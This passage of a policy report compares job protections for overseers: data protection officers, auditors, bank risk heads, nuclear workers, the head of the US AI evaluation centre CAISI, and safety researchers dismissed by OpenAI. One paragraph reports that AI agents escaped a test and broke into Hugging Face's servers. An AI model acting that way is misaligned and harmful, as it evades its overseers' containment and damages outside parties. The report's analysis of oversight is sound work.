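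Like András Jóri in Hungary, LH did not have to prove a hidden motive, and Leistritz may not have had one. The drawback is that a company that honestly plans to outsource the work may have to keep paying someone it no longer needs.

The officer lost the second German case. In June 2015 the chipmaker X-FAB and its parent and sister companies in Germany appointed an employee, FC, as their data protection officer. FC also chaired X-FAB's works council, the elected body that represents employees. In December 2017 the companies removed him as data protection officer at the request of the data protection commissioner for the state of Thuringia, saying the two roles were incompatible.

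The CJEU explained in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would be reviewing their own decisions. It added that national law must not force a company to keep an officer who has lost their independence in this way.

Germany's Bundesarbeitsgericht applied that test in June in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023). A works council decides which personal data to request from the employer and how to process them, and its chair represents it in carrying out those decisions. The court therefore held that X-FAB had been entitled to remove FC, who chaired its works council, as data protection officer. FC remained an employee. The case had taken five and a half years.

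Conflict of interest is a sensible ground for removal, but a company could abuse it. Because the company controls an officer's other duties, it could give a troublesome officer a conflicting task and later cite the conflict. The GDPR makes the company responsible for preventing such conflicts, so a judge has reason to be suspicious if the company created one. In FC's case, pretext seems less likely because the request for removal came from an outside authority, though X-FAB may still have been happy to comply.

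### Statutory auditors

A statutory auditor is an accountant or firm that examines a company's accounts because the law requires it. The company pays the auditor, and its managers may want to replace one who rejects their figures. Article 38 of the EU's Audit Directive (current text, EUR-Lex, 2026) therefore allows dismissal only on proper grounds, which exclude differences of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedure. Managers can still complain about the auditor's fees or slow service when their real objection is to an audit finding.

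The directive also has shareholders choose the auditor, although countries may use another system if it keeps the auditor independent of management. If an auditor leaves before the term ends, the company and the auditor must each explain why to the public authority that oversees auditors, which can then compare their explanations.

Most tenure rules protect overseers from the people they oversee, but do little about overseers who are too lenient. Article 38 also deals with lenient auditors. At listed companies, banks and other public-interest firms, the oversight authority or shareholders with at least 5 percent of the votes or capital can ask a court to dismiss the auditor on proper grounds.

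The United States relies on disclosure instead. A listed company can change its auditor without proving cause, but it must tell the public. According to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, the company must file a Form 8-K, the form for important company news, within four business days of an auditor's resignation, dismissal or refusal to stand for reappointment. It cannot wait for its annual report to disclose the change.

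Companies generally do not have to say why they dismissed an auditor, but they must disclose disagreements with the auditor over the previous two financial years and the months since, as staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, have confirmed. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly. *AS 1310* (2024), a standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, took effect in December 2025 and requires the auditor to make sure that the SEC knows the relationship has ended.

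Disclosing an auditor's resignation can warn investors within days, though it can't establish whether the auditor or management is right. Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer on 24 October 2024, and the company disclosed the resignation four business days later. The filing quoted the auditor as "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Super Micro's shares fell by about a third on the day of the disclosure. A special committee of the board later said it had found no misconduct by management, and a new auditor approved the accounts but reported serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls.

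Figures on auditor changes are also hard to interpret. The PCAOB's *Data Points* found that 29 percent of companies that had to make a major correction to past accounts changed auditors, compared with an average of 11 percent of all companies between 2005 and 2024. Some of those companies may have punished an auditor for insisting on the correction, while others may have replaced one who had missed the error, as shareholders would want. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) notes that some auditors also leave by choice.

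### Heads of risk at banks

A bank's head of risk has to tell colleagues when profitable business may be too dangerous. Under Article 76(5) of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove the head of risk without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the board members who oversee the executives. A chief executive therefore cannot remove the head of risk alone, though the directive does not list acceptable reasons for removal. The head of risk must also have direct access to those board members.

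Paul Moore had no such rule to rely on when he lost his job as head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS in 2004. Moore said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, told him he was redundant because of a reorganisation. His work passed to an executive with a background in sales and no experience of running a risk department.

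Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, which HBOS settled in 2005 on terms that required him to stay quiet. The bank also hired the accounting firm KPMG to examine his allegations, and KPMG sided with the bank. Moore did not regard KPMG as independent because it was HBOS's auditor. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, accepted the bank's changes to its risk department as appropriate.

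HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. Moore made his allegations public in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. Crosby, who denied the allegations, had become deputy chair of the regulator and resigned from that post the next day.

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that HBOS's risk department had low status and that its successive heads lacked the experience and authority to restrain the business divisions. This supports Moore's general complaint. But HBOS failed mainly because of bad loans to companies and unstable funding, whereas his job was to make sure it followed the regulator's rules. The commission's criticism also does not prove that Crosby dismissed him for his warnings.

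Prior board approval might not have saved Moore, because it gives little protection when the board shares the chief executive's appetite for growth. The directors could have questioned Crosby before Moore left, and would have had to take responsibility for the choice of Moore's successor. But they might well have agreed with Crosby, since the bank later relied on a review that rejected Moore's claims. The original EU rule might also not have covered Moore, because it applied only to the head of risk as a whole. A 2024 amendment extended it to the heads of compliance and internal audit, which is closer to the job he had.

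People outside the firm may also never learn why an officer was removed. In 2015 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommended that a bank publicly disclose the removal of its chief risk officer and discuss the reasons with its banking supervisor, but the committee's principles are not binding.

### Nuclear workers at Millstone

US law has long protected nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The department applies the same contributing-factor test that protects federal whistleblowers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its licence, under its own employee-protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7. Under that rule, employers can still discipline a worker who has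 raised a concern if they have legitimate reasons.

These protections were already in force when the Millstone nuclear plant became a national scandal. George Galatis, an engineer there, had objected for years to how the plant moved spent fuel out of its oldest reactor, and said he had been harassed for it. *Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut, and an NRC review later that year described a workplace that did not tolerate dissent.

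In October 1996 the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to pay for an independent monitor, and Little Harbor Consultants took the job. The NRC would not allow a restart until it was satisfied, which gave the company a strong financial reason to cooperate.

One of the company's changes was an executive review board of senior managers. Supervisors had to bring any proposal for serious discipline to the board first, and the board considered whether it might be retaliation for raising a safety concern. The board could stop or change the punishment while the worker was still in the job. A board that sees every serious case can also compare each proposed punishment with those others received for the same conduct.

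The monitor and the company tracked progress by looking at whether employees were willing to report problems, whether managers dealt with those reports properly, whether people trusted a separate programme for confidential concerns, and whether managers could recognise and correct retaliation. Little Harbor interviewed workers and reported publicly to the NRC. By mid-1998 the NRC was satisfied enough to let one reactor restart. A second followed in 1999, but the third never reopened.

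The improvement was probably real, but nobody can say how much of it came from the review board. Northeast Utilities had also replaced senior managers, retrained supervisors and accepted outside monitoring. Employees knew that the plant's future depended partly on their interview answers, which may have led some to answer more positively. A rise in reported concerns is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the plant has more problems or that workers are less afraid to report them.

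A review board could also teach managers to prepare better pretexts. A company panel could make a dishonest removal look impartial, a danger that judges saw in Robert Whitmore's case. The outside monitor at Millstone made that harder. In 2005 the NRC issued industry-wide guidance that described reviewing discipline in advance as a useful practice but did not require it.

### How the four models compare

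| | Who decides | Who is told | When the check happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer, Germany | The company, if it has just cause | The officer; no duty to give the regulator reasons | Afterwards, in court | The dismissal is void |
| Auditor, EU | Usually shareholders, on proper grounds | The oversight authority, with reasons | Mostly afterwards | Depends on national law |
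| Auditor, US | Usually the board's audit committee | The SEC and the public, within four business days | Afterwards | No right to keep the client |
| Head of risk, EU banks | The board in its supervisory role | The board | Before removal | Depends on national law |
| Nuclear worker, Millstone | Managers, subject to the review board | The review board | Before discipline | The board can stop it; the Labor Department can order reinstatement |

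German law offers the strongest formal remedy, but LH and FC each waited more than four years for a final answer. Reviewing a dismissal before it happens avoids that delay and costs the company less if the dismissal would have been a mistake. Its weakness is that the reviewers usually work for the company or sit on its board. The two methods work well together because a court can later examine what the board knew when it approved the dismissal.

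Disclosure suits auditors partly because an audit firm has other clients and can survive losing one. An employee who publicly contradicts a former employer risks not finding another job, and may have signed a settlement like Moore's. US companies have to report the departure of certain senior executives on Form 8-K, but a head of safety or risk is often not on the list, and the company usually does not have to explain why an executive left. A useful disclosure rule for internal overseers would have to give them the right to reply, as auditors have, as well as require the company to announce their departure.

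All four models depend on an authority that can punish the company. Data protection regulators can fine a company up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's rules on data protection officers. In 2022 Berlin's regulator fined a company 525,000 euros over its officer's conflict of interest. The SEC can act against a company that hides a dispute with its auditor, and bank supervisors and the NRC can restrict or withdraw a licence. The company that ran Millstone set up the review board itself, but it did so while its reactors were shut down on the NRC's orders.

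Legislators can also remove protection that depends on a statute. In December 2025 Germany's chancellor and state premiers agreed to drop the national duty to appoint data protection officers, which goes further than the GDPR's. BvD, the officers' professional association, objected in its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) that companies would still have all their other data protection duties, and that the change would merely shift the work to management and increase legal bills.

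The German interior ministry's draft law of 27 November 2026 would end the national duty to appoint a data protection officer from January 2028, according to de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog. The duty now applies to companies where at least 20 people regularly work with automated data processing, and to some smaller ones. Under the draft, the special protection from dismissal would cover only officers whom EU law requires a company to have. The others could stay on as voluntary appointees, but their employers would no longer need just cause to dismiss them. The GDPR would still forbid punishing them for their work. The draft has no transitional rule for officers already in post.

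## How secure are the heads of government AI evaluation institutes?

A data protection officer at a German company has far more job security than the head of the US government's AI evaluation institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No statute gives CAISI's director a fixed term, limits the grounds for dismissal or requires notice. Two directors left between April and July 2026, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

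Only the first departure looks like a removal. The Commerce Department gave almost no reason for it and did not need one, so it did not clearly use a pretext. A bill that a House committee approved in June would establish the centre in law but leave its director just as easy to dismiss.

### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, and the administration asks AI developers to submit new models for voluntary review,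 according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

Congress pays for the centre but has never passed a law establishing it. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of what the British government spends on its equivalent, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

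A commerce secretary can therefore rename or reorganise the centre without new legislation, and the director has only the rights of an ordinary federal employee. A director in the first week would not yet have the right to appeal a dismissal. A longer-serving director could lose that right if the president moved the job into Schedule Policy/Career, and the job would be an obvious candidate because the director helps write AI standards.

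### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the post of CAISI director in April 2026, four days into the job. The White House stepped in to remove him, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. By the department's account, Burns was still going through onboarding, so he may never have fully taken up the post.

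According to MeriTalk's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, anonymous sources gave a more specific reason for Burns's removal, saying the White House had realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

Burns's recent work at Anthropic could have been a fair objection. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and someone who has just left a company may go easy on it. But governments usually deal with that by keeping officials out of decisions about a former employer, and Burns's employment history was easy to check before hiring him. If the sources are right, hostility to Anthropic explains the speed of his removal better than concern about a conflict of interest does. The White House was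 probably not reacting to anything he found as director, since he had been in the job for only four days.

The department could be this vague because the director had no protection from removal. Under a for-cause rule, it would have had to openly give Anthropic as its reason and defend that in court, or find some other charge. Under a notice-and-reasons rule like the one for inspectors general, Congress would have been entitled to an explanation. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking about the centre's leadership almost four months later. Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer.

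Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention that the appointment was temporary. The omission is slightly suspicious, but there is no public evidence that anyone forced Fall out, so his departure counts as a resignation.

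NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in only three weeks earlier, also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November. A long vacancy helps an administration that wants control of an institute, because there is no permanent director to object to its instructions or attract attention by leaving. The vacancy may also just mean that the job is hard to fill. After what happened to Burns, a researcher from a leading AI company would have good reason to hesitate, and those companies employ many of the people best qualified to run the tests.

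### How the reports stopped

The administration also limited what CAISI could tell the public, which did not require removing anyone. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report.

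Trump had signed the order on 2 June. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. This offers a reasonable argument for a pause, because a detailed report on how well a model can break into computers might help attackers, and someone has to decide which results to classify.

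But the pause also affected work that the administration's allies valued. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials on 30 June to let publication resume, in a letter posted by his office (2026). He praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones. Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Revealing that a Chinese chatbot repeats propaganda seems unlikely to help a hacker.

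For-cause protection would not have prevented any of this. A director with a guaranteed five-year term would still have had to follow a lawful instruction not to publish, and refusing might have been cause for dismissal. David Neal, the British borders inspector, faced much the same problem.

### Does it help to be close to the White House?

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns joined and left. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked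 to report informally to a White House office.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decision-making on AI. This explanation is plausible, because CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, and its results are of little use if they reach decision-makers late. Supporters of the move also argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

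Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The companies' interests may be mixed, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer that takes testing seriously might want a strong government tester, if only because good results from one would be more credible.

The case for influence is stronger than the case for money, because Congress decides the budget and lawmakers from both parties were already trying to raise it before the October plan. But an evaluator does not need to work for the president's staff to be heard by them. Under the bill that the House committee approved, the centre would stay in the Commerce Department, but its director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The informal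 reporting line also means that outsiders cannot easily tell who gave an instruction. If someone tells the centre to drop a test, neither Congress nor the public may know whom to ask about it.

### Britain, the EU and the United Nations

CAISI's foreign counterparts have different legal arrangements, but none has an independent head with strong protection against removal.

| Body | Where it sits | Security of the people in charge | Power over AI companies |
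|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | No term or special protection | None; testing is voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK science and technology ministry | Ordinary civil service employment rights | None; testing is voluntary |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU staff rules, which allow early retirement of senior officials | Can demand access to models and restrict or withdraw them |
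| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office | Renewable two-year terms | None of its own |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Appointed by the General Assembly | Three-year terms | None |

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, so ministers could merge or close it without Parliament's approval. Its director is a civil servant and can challenge an unfair dismissal before an employment tribunal after a qualifying period, or from the first day if the dismissal was for whistleblowing. But tribunals usually award money rather than reinstatement, and the ministry can move the director to another post without a dismissal.

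Even so, the British institute has had an easier time. It was still publishing in October 2026, when it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers test advanced models, according to Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026). The law can explain little of this difference, because both institutes are units within ministries and neither has a legal right to exist. Better explanations are a larger budget, steadier political support and a civil service that ministers do not normally purge, though these could change with a new government.

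The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission generally needs a disciplinary procedure to dismiss an official for misconduct, but it can retire its most senior officials "in the interests of the service" without one and without proving wrongdoing. The court rulings that protected Hungary's data protection supervisor and Spain's telecoms regulators would probably not help the head of the AI Office, because they rested on EU laws that required those regulators to be independent, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission itself.

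The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, which can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Under Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable terms of two years. They may not take instructions from anyone and must be independent of AI developers, so an expert who joined an AI company would no longer qualify. With terms this short, non-renewal is a bigger danger than early removal, because the Commission could drop a troublesome expert after two years without accusing them of anything. But dropping one expert would not silence a panel of up to 60, whereas replacing the head of an institute can change what the whole institute does.

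The General Assembly appoints the United Nations panel's 40 members for three years on the secretary-general's recommendation. They summarise research on AI's risks and benefits but do not test models. No single government can dismiss them, but José Bustani had the same protection and was still removed after a campaign led by the United States. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and are not UN employees, so they probably could not take a case to a staff tribunal as he did.

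### What the bills in Congress would change

Several bills would establish CAISI by statute. The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, has the most detailed public text. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026.

The bill would give the commerce secretary three months to appoint a qualified director, but it sets no term, no grounds for dismissal and no duty to notify Congress. The secretary could therefore dismiss a future director as quickly as Burns lost the job. The deadline also seems to cover only the first appointment, so a later vacancy could last as long as the present one.

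The director "may" publish evaluations at their discretion. This is better than nothing, since it would make an order from the White House harder to justify. But a director the secretary can dismiss at any time is unlikely to insist on publishing. Companies' information would also stay confidential unless they agreed to release it, so a developer might be able to block parts of an unwelcome report.

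The bill authorises $20 million a year until 2032, although the centre would expire five years after the bill became law. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment so that members could settle the figure later. He did the same with a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially hired technical experts.

Earlier that month, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a much broader House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. Its clause on the director requires only that the commerce secretary appoint one. In February, two Democrats and two Republicans in the Senate introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also put CAISI into law, MeriTalk reported. Any of these bills that has not passed by the time the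 current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

A statute that did not give the centre's head tenure would still protect the centre, though it would protect the head less. The secretary could no longer abolish the centre by memo, and Congress would have a formal basis for asking about its work.

### Would an AI testing body exercise executive power?

Even if Congress gave the director for-cause protection, a president could argue that it was unconstitutional under *Trump v. Slaughter*. The outcome would depend on whether the body exercises executive power, and so on what it does and where in the government it sits.

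A body that only tests and reports has a good argument that it does not exercise executive power, which the majority described as acting "against private parties". Companies hand their models over voluntarily. The House bill denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" and would bar any government from using the information companies supply to regulate them. Chief Justice John Roberts's examples of bodies without executive power included the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University. He cited an earlier opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who saw no strict constitutional obstacle to a "branchless" agency with no governmental power.

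The president's lawyers would reply that the centre, unlike the Boy Scouts, is part of the Commerce Department. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Roberts concluded that everyone within the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, and a Commerce Department unit is plainly within it. The centre's classified tests and its advice to the National Security Council also look more like help for the president than for Congress. The lawyers could also cite the October ruling against Alvin Brown of the National Transportation Safety Board.

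They might add that a bad test result can cost a developer a lot of money. This argument seems weaker, because a newspaper can do the same damage with an accurate story, and the powers that the majority called executive all involved legal force, such as binding rules, penalties and lawsuits.

A testing unit inside the Commerce Department would probably struggle to defend for-cause protection for its head. A body that worked for Congress would have a much better chance. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president.

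The commerce secretary appoints the director of a unit like CAISI, so the director might also argue that they are a protected inferior officer. Before *Slaughter*, the Court recognised an exception to the president's removal power for inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", as the Congressional Research Service notes. A director who runs tests and publishes voluntary guidance makes little policy, but does administer an office. A director with no power to bind anyone might instead be an employee, whom civil service law can protect, rather than a constitutional "officer". It is still unclear whether *Slaughter* lets a president fire apolitical scientific experts, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*.

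For-cause protection would almost certainly fail, however, if the body could block the release of a model, because refusing permission to sell a product is a very clear case of executing the law against a private party. Licensing raises the same problem. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have licensed private organisations to audit AI developers, and any official who could withdraw those licences would be exercising power over those organisations.

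A power to compel access is harder to classify. Congress can demand documents for its own inquiries, so a body that did so on Congress's behalf might still count as "investigative and informative". But Roberts remarked that investigative powers are executive, and a court would probably see a legal order to hand over an unreleased model as closer to law enforcement than to research.

Congress can most easily protect an evaluator from the president if the evaluator has no legal power over companies, but then a developer can stop cooperating whenever the tests become inconvenient. If Congress gives the evaluator power to insist on access, it will probably have to let the president fire the evaluator at will.

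*Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive, so it does not bind the states. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a state centre for "independent" testing of frontier AI systems, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). A president could not dismiss the centre's head, and how easily a governor could will depend on New York law and the terms the state sets for the job.

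## How secure are safety staff and outside evaluators at AI companies?

The Commerce Department said almost nothing about why it removed the head of the US government's AI evaluation institute. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information but gave no details that an outsider could check.

Safety staff at US AI companies usually have no fixed term and can be dismissed without cause. State law gives them some protection if they report a serious danger to a manager or to the government, but very little if they discuss the same danger with a private evaluator. The evaluators are even less secure, because a company can end their access to its models without dismissing anyone.

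### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can tell what an AI model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October.

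In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

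OpenAI then tried to find the source of a leak. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information had published an article about the design of OpenAI's new Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company's security team called the three into meetings that month. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

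According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The company suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. They say they never shared its confidential information with anyone outside the company.

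Greenblatt had worked on OpenAI's premises as a METR contractor during the Hugging Face investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some contact with him would therefore have been part of Korbak's job. But permission to study one incident does not include permission to learn how a new model works, so Greenblatt's role does not settle whether anyone broke a rule.

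OpenAI has explained the dismissals publicly only in general terms. It first said that the researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

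The researchers have been more specific. This table lists the grounds on which they say they were dismissed. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed those grounds.

| | Ground, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
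| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and kept board members and senior executives informed |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the ground for his removal only orally. The three also deny leaking to The Information, and argue that the article damaged their own campaign for companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They had heard rumours that OpenAI also suspected them over a memo written for the board, but they say nobody had raised it with them, so they had no chance to reply.

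Balesni wrote on social media that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The joint letter is more careful. Its main complaint is that OpenAI dismissed them for conduct it had accepted the month before, which could be true even if the company honestly believed they had broken its rules. The three used the word "pretext" in the letter to describe a separate fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside auditors less access.

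On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. As members of the House minority, they could not issue a subpoena on their own, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

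### What would separate a breach from a pretext

Even if the researchers broke a rule, they may have lost their jobs for another reason. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would help show why.

- The messages themselves matter most. A copy showing that a confidential design detail reached someone who was not cleared to have it would greatly strengthen OpenAI's case. If the messages have disappeared, there may be no copy. People use that setting to hide leaks and also for ordinary privacy, so it proves little unless OpenAI had banned it for work.
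- A written rule, dated before the conversations, would show whether the researchers could have known where the limit was. A rule that OpenAI wrote afterwards would support their complaint.
- Access logs and Wang's request to the IT department should confirm or refute her account fairly easily.
- OpenAI's treatment of other staff would show whether it normally enforces the rule. If dozens of employees discussed work with outside researchers on their own phones and only three safety campaigners lost their jobs, the information rule would look like an excuse.
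- The list of people whose phones the security team asked to see would show how the inquiry began. A search that covered everyone who knew about Astra's design would look like a real leak inquiry. A search limited to these three would look worse, though it would have an innocent explanation too, since the article was about monitorability and that was what two of them worked on.
- Emails between the executives who took the decision might show that they were tired of the researchers' safety work before the leak. Or they might show that executives had backed it, as Balesni says, which would weaken the case for a hidden motive.

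OpenAI also had a plausible reason to become strict suddenly. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position might sincerely stop tolerating informal contacts that it had allowed all summer.

The phone inspection could also raise a question under California law, which generally forbids employers to ask for employees' private messages. The law makes an exception if the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and OpenAI would presumably rely on that exception. A court would then have to consider what grounds the company had for suspecting each of the three before inspecting their phones.

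### Earlier disputes at AI companies

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

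Leopold Aschenbrenner's case at OpenAI is closer to the recent one. After a major security incident, he sent the board a memo about the company's weak security and received an official warning for it. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed him for an alleged leak. He had shown a safety and security document to three outside researchers and said that doing so was normal practice at the time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. By his account, the company also questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him, as Zvi recounts in the AI newsletter issue *OpenAI #8*.

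Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. OpenAI denied this in 2024, saying the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is accurate, OpenAI told him its motive but hid it from the public.

Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The allegation is unrelated to her safety work, so a court would have to examine the colleague's complaint and how OpenAI had handled similar ones to judge whether it was a pretext.

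These cases form a pattern, but not necessarily one of pretexts. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they will break confidentiality rules more often even if managers enforce those rules fairly.

A company can also close the whole team. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, executives typically lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, some members protest in public, and the company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says that safety is now everyone's job.

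In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new safety committee that he would help lead, as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

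In July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reportedly split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says it has not disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Even if the report is right, the company may have thought the work belonged in other teams. A reorganisation is hard for employees to challenge in court, because nobody has accused them of anything and some may still have jobs.

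### Which disclosures the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most important law for safety staff because the leading US AI companies employ most of them in California. It applies to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors or employees in other jobs.

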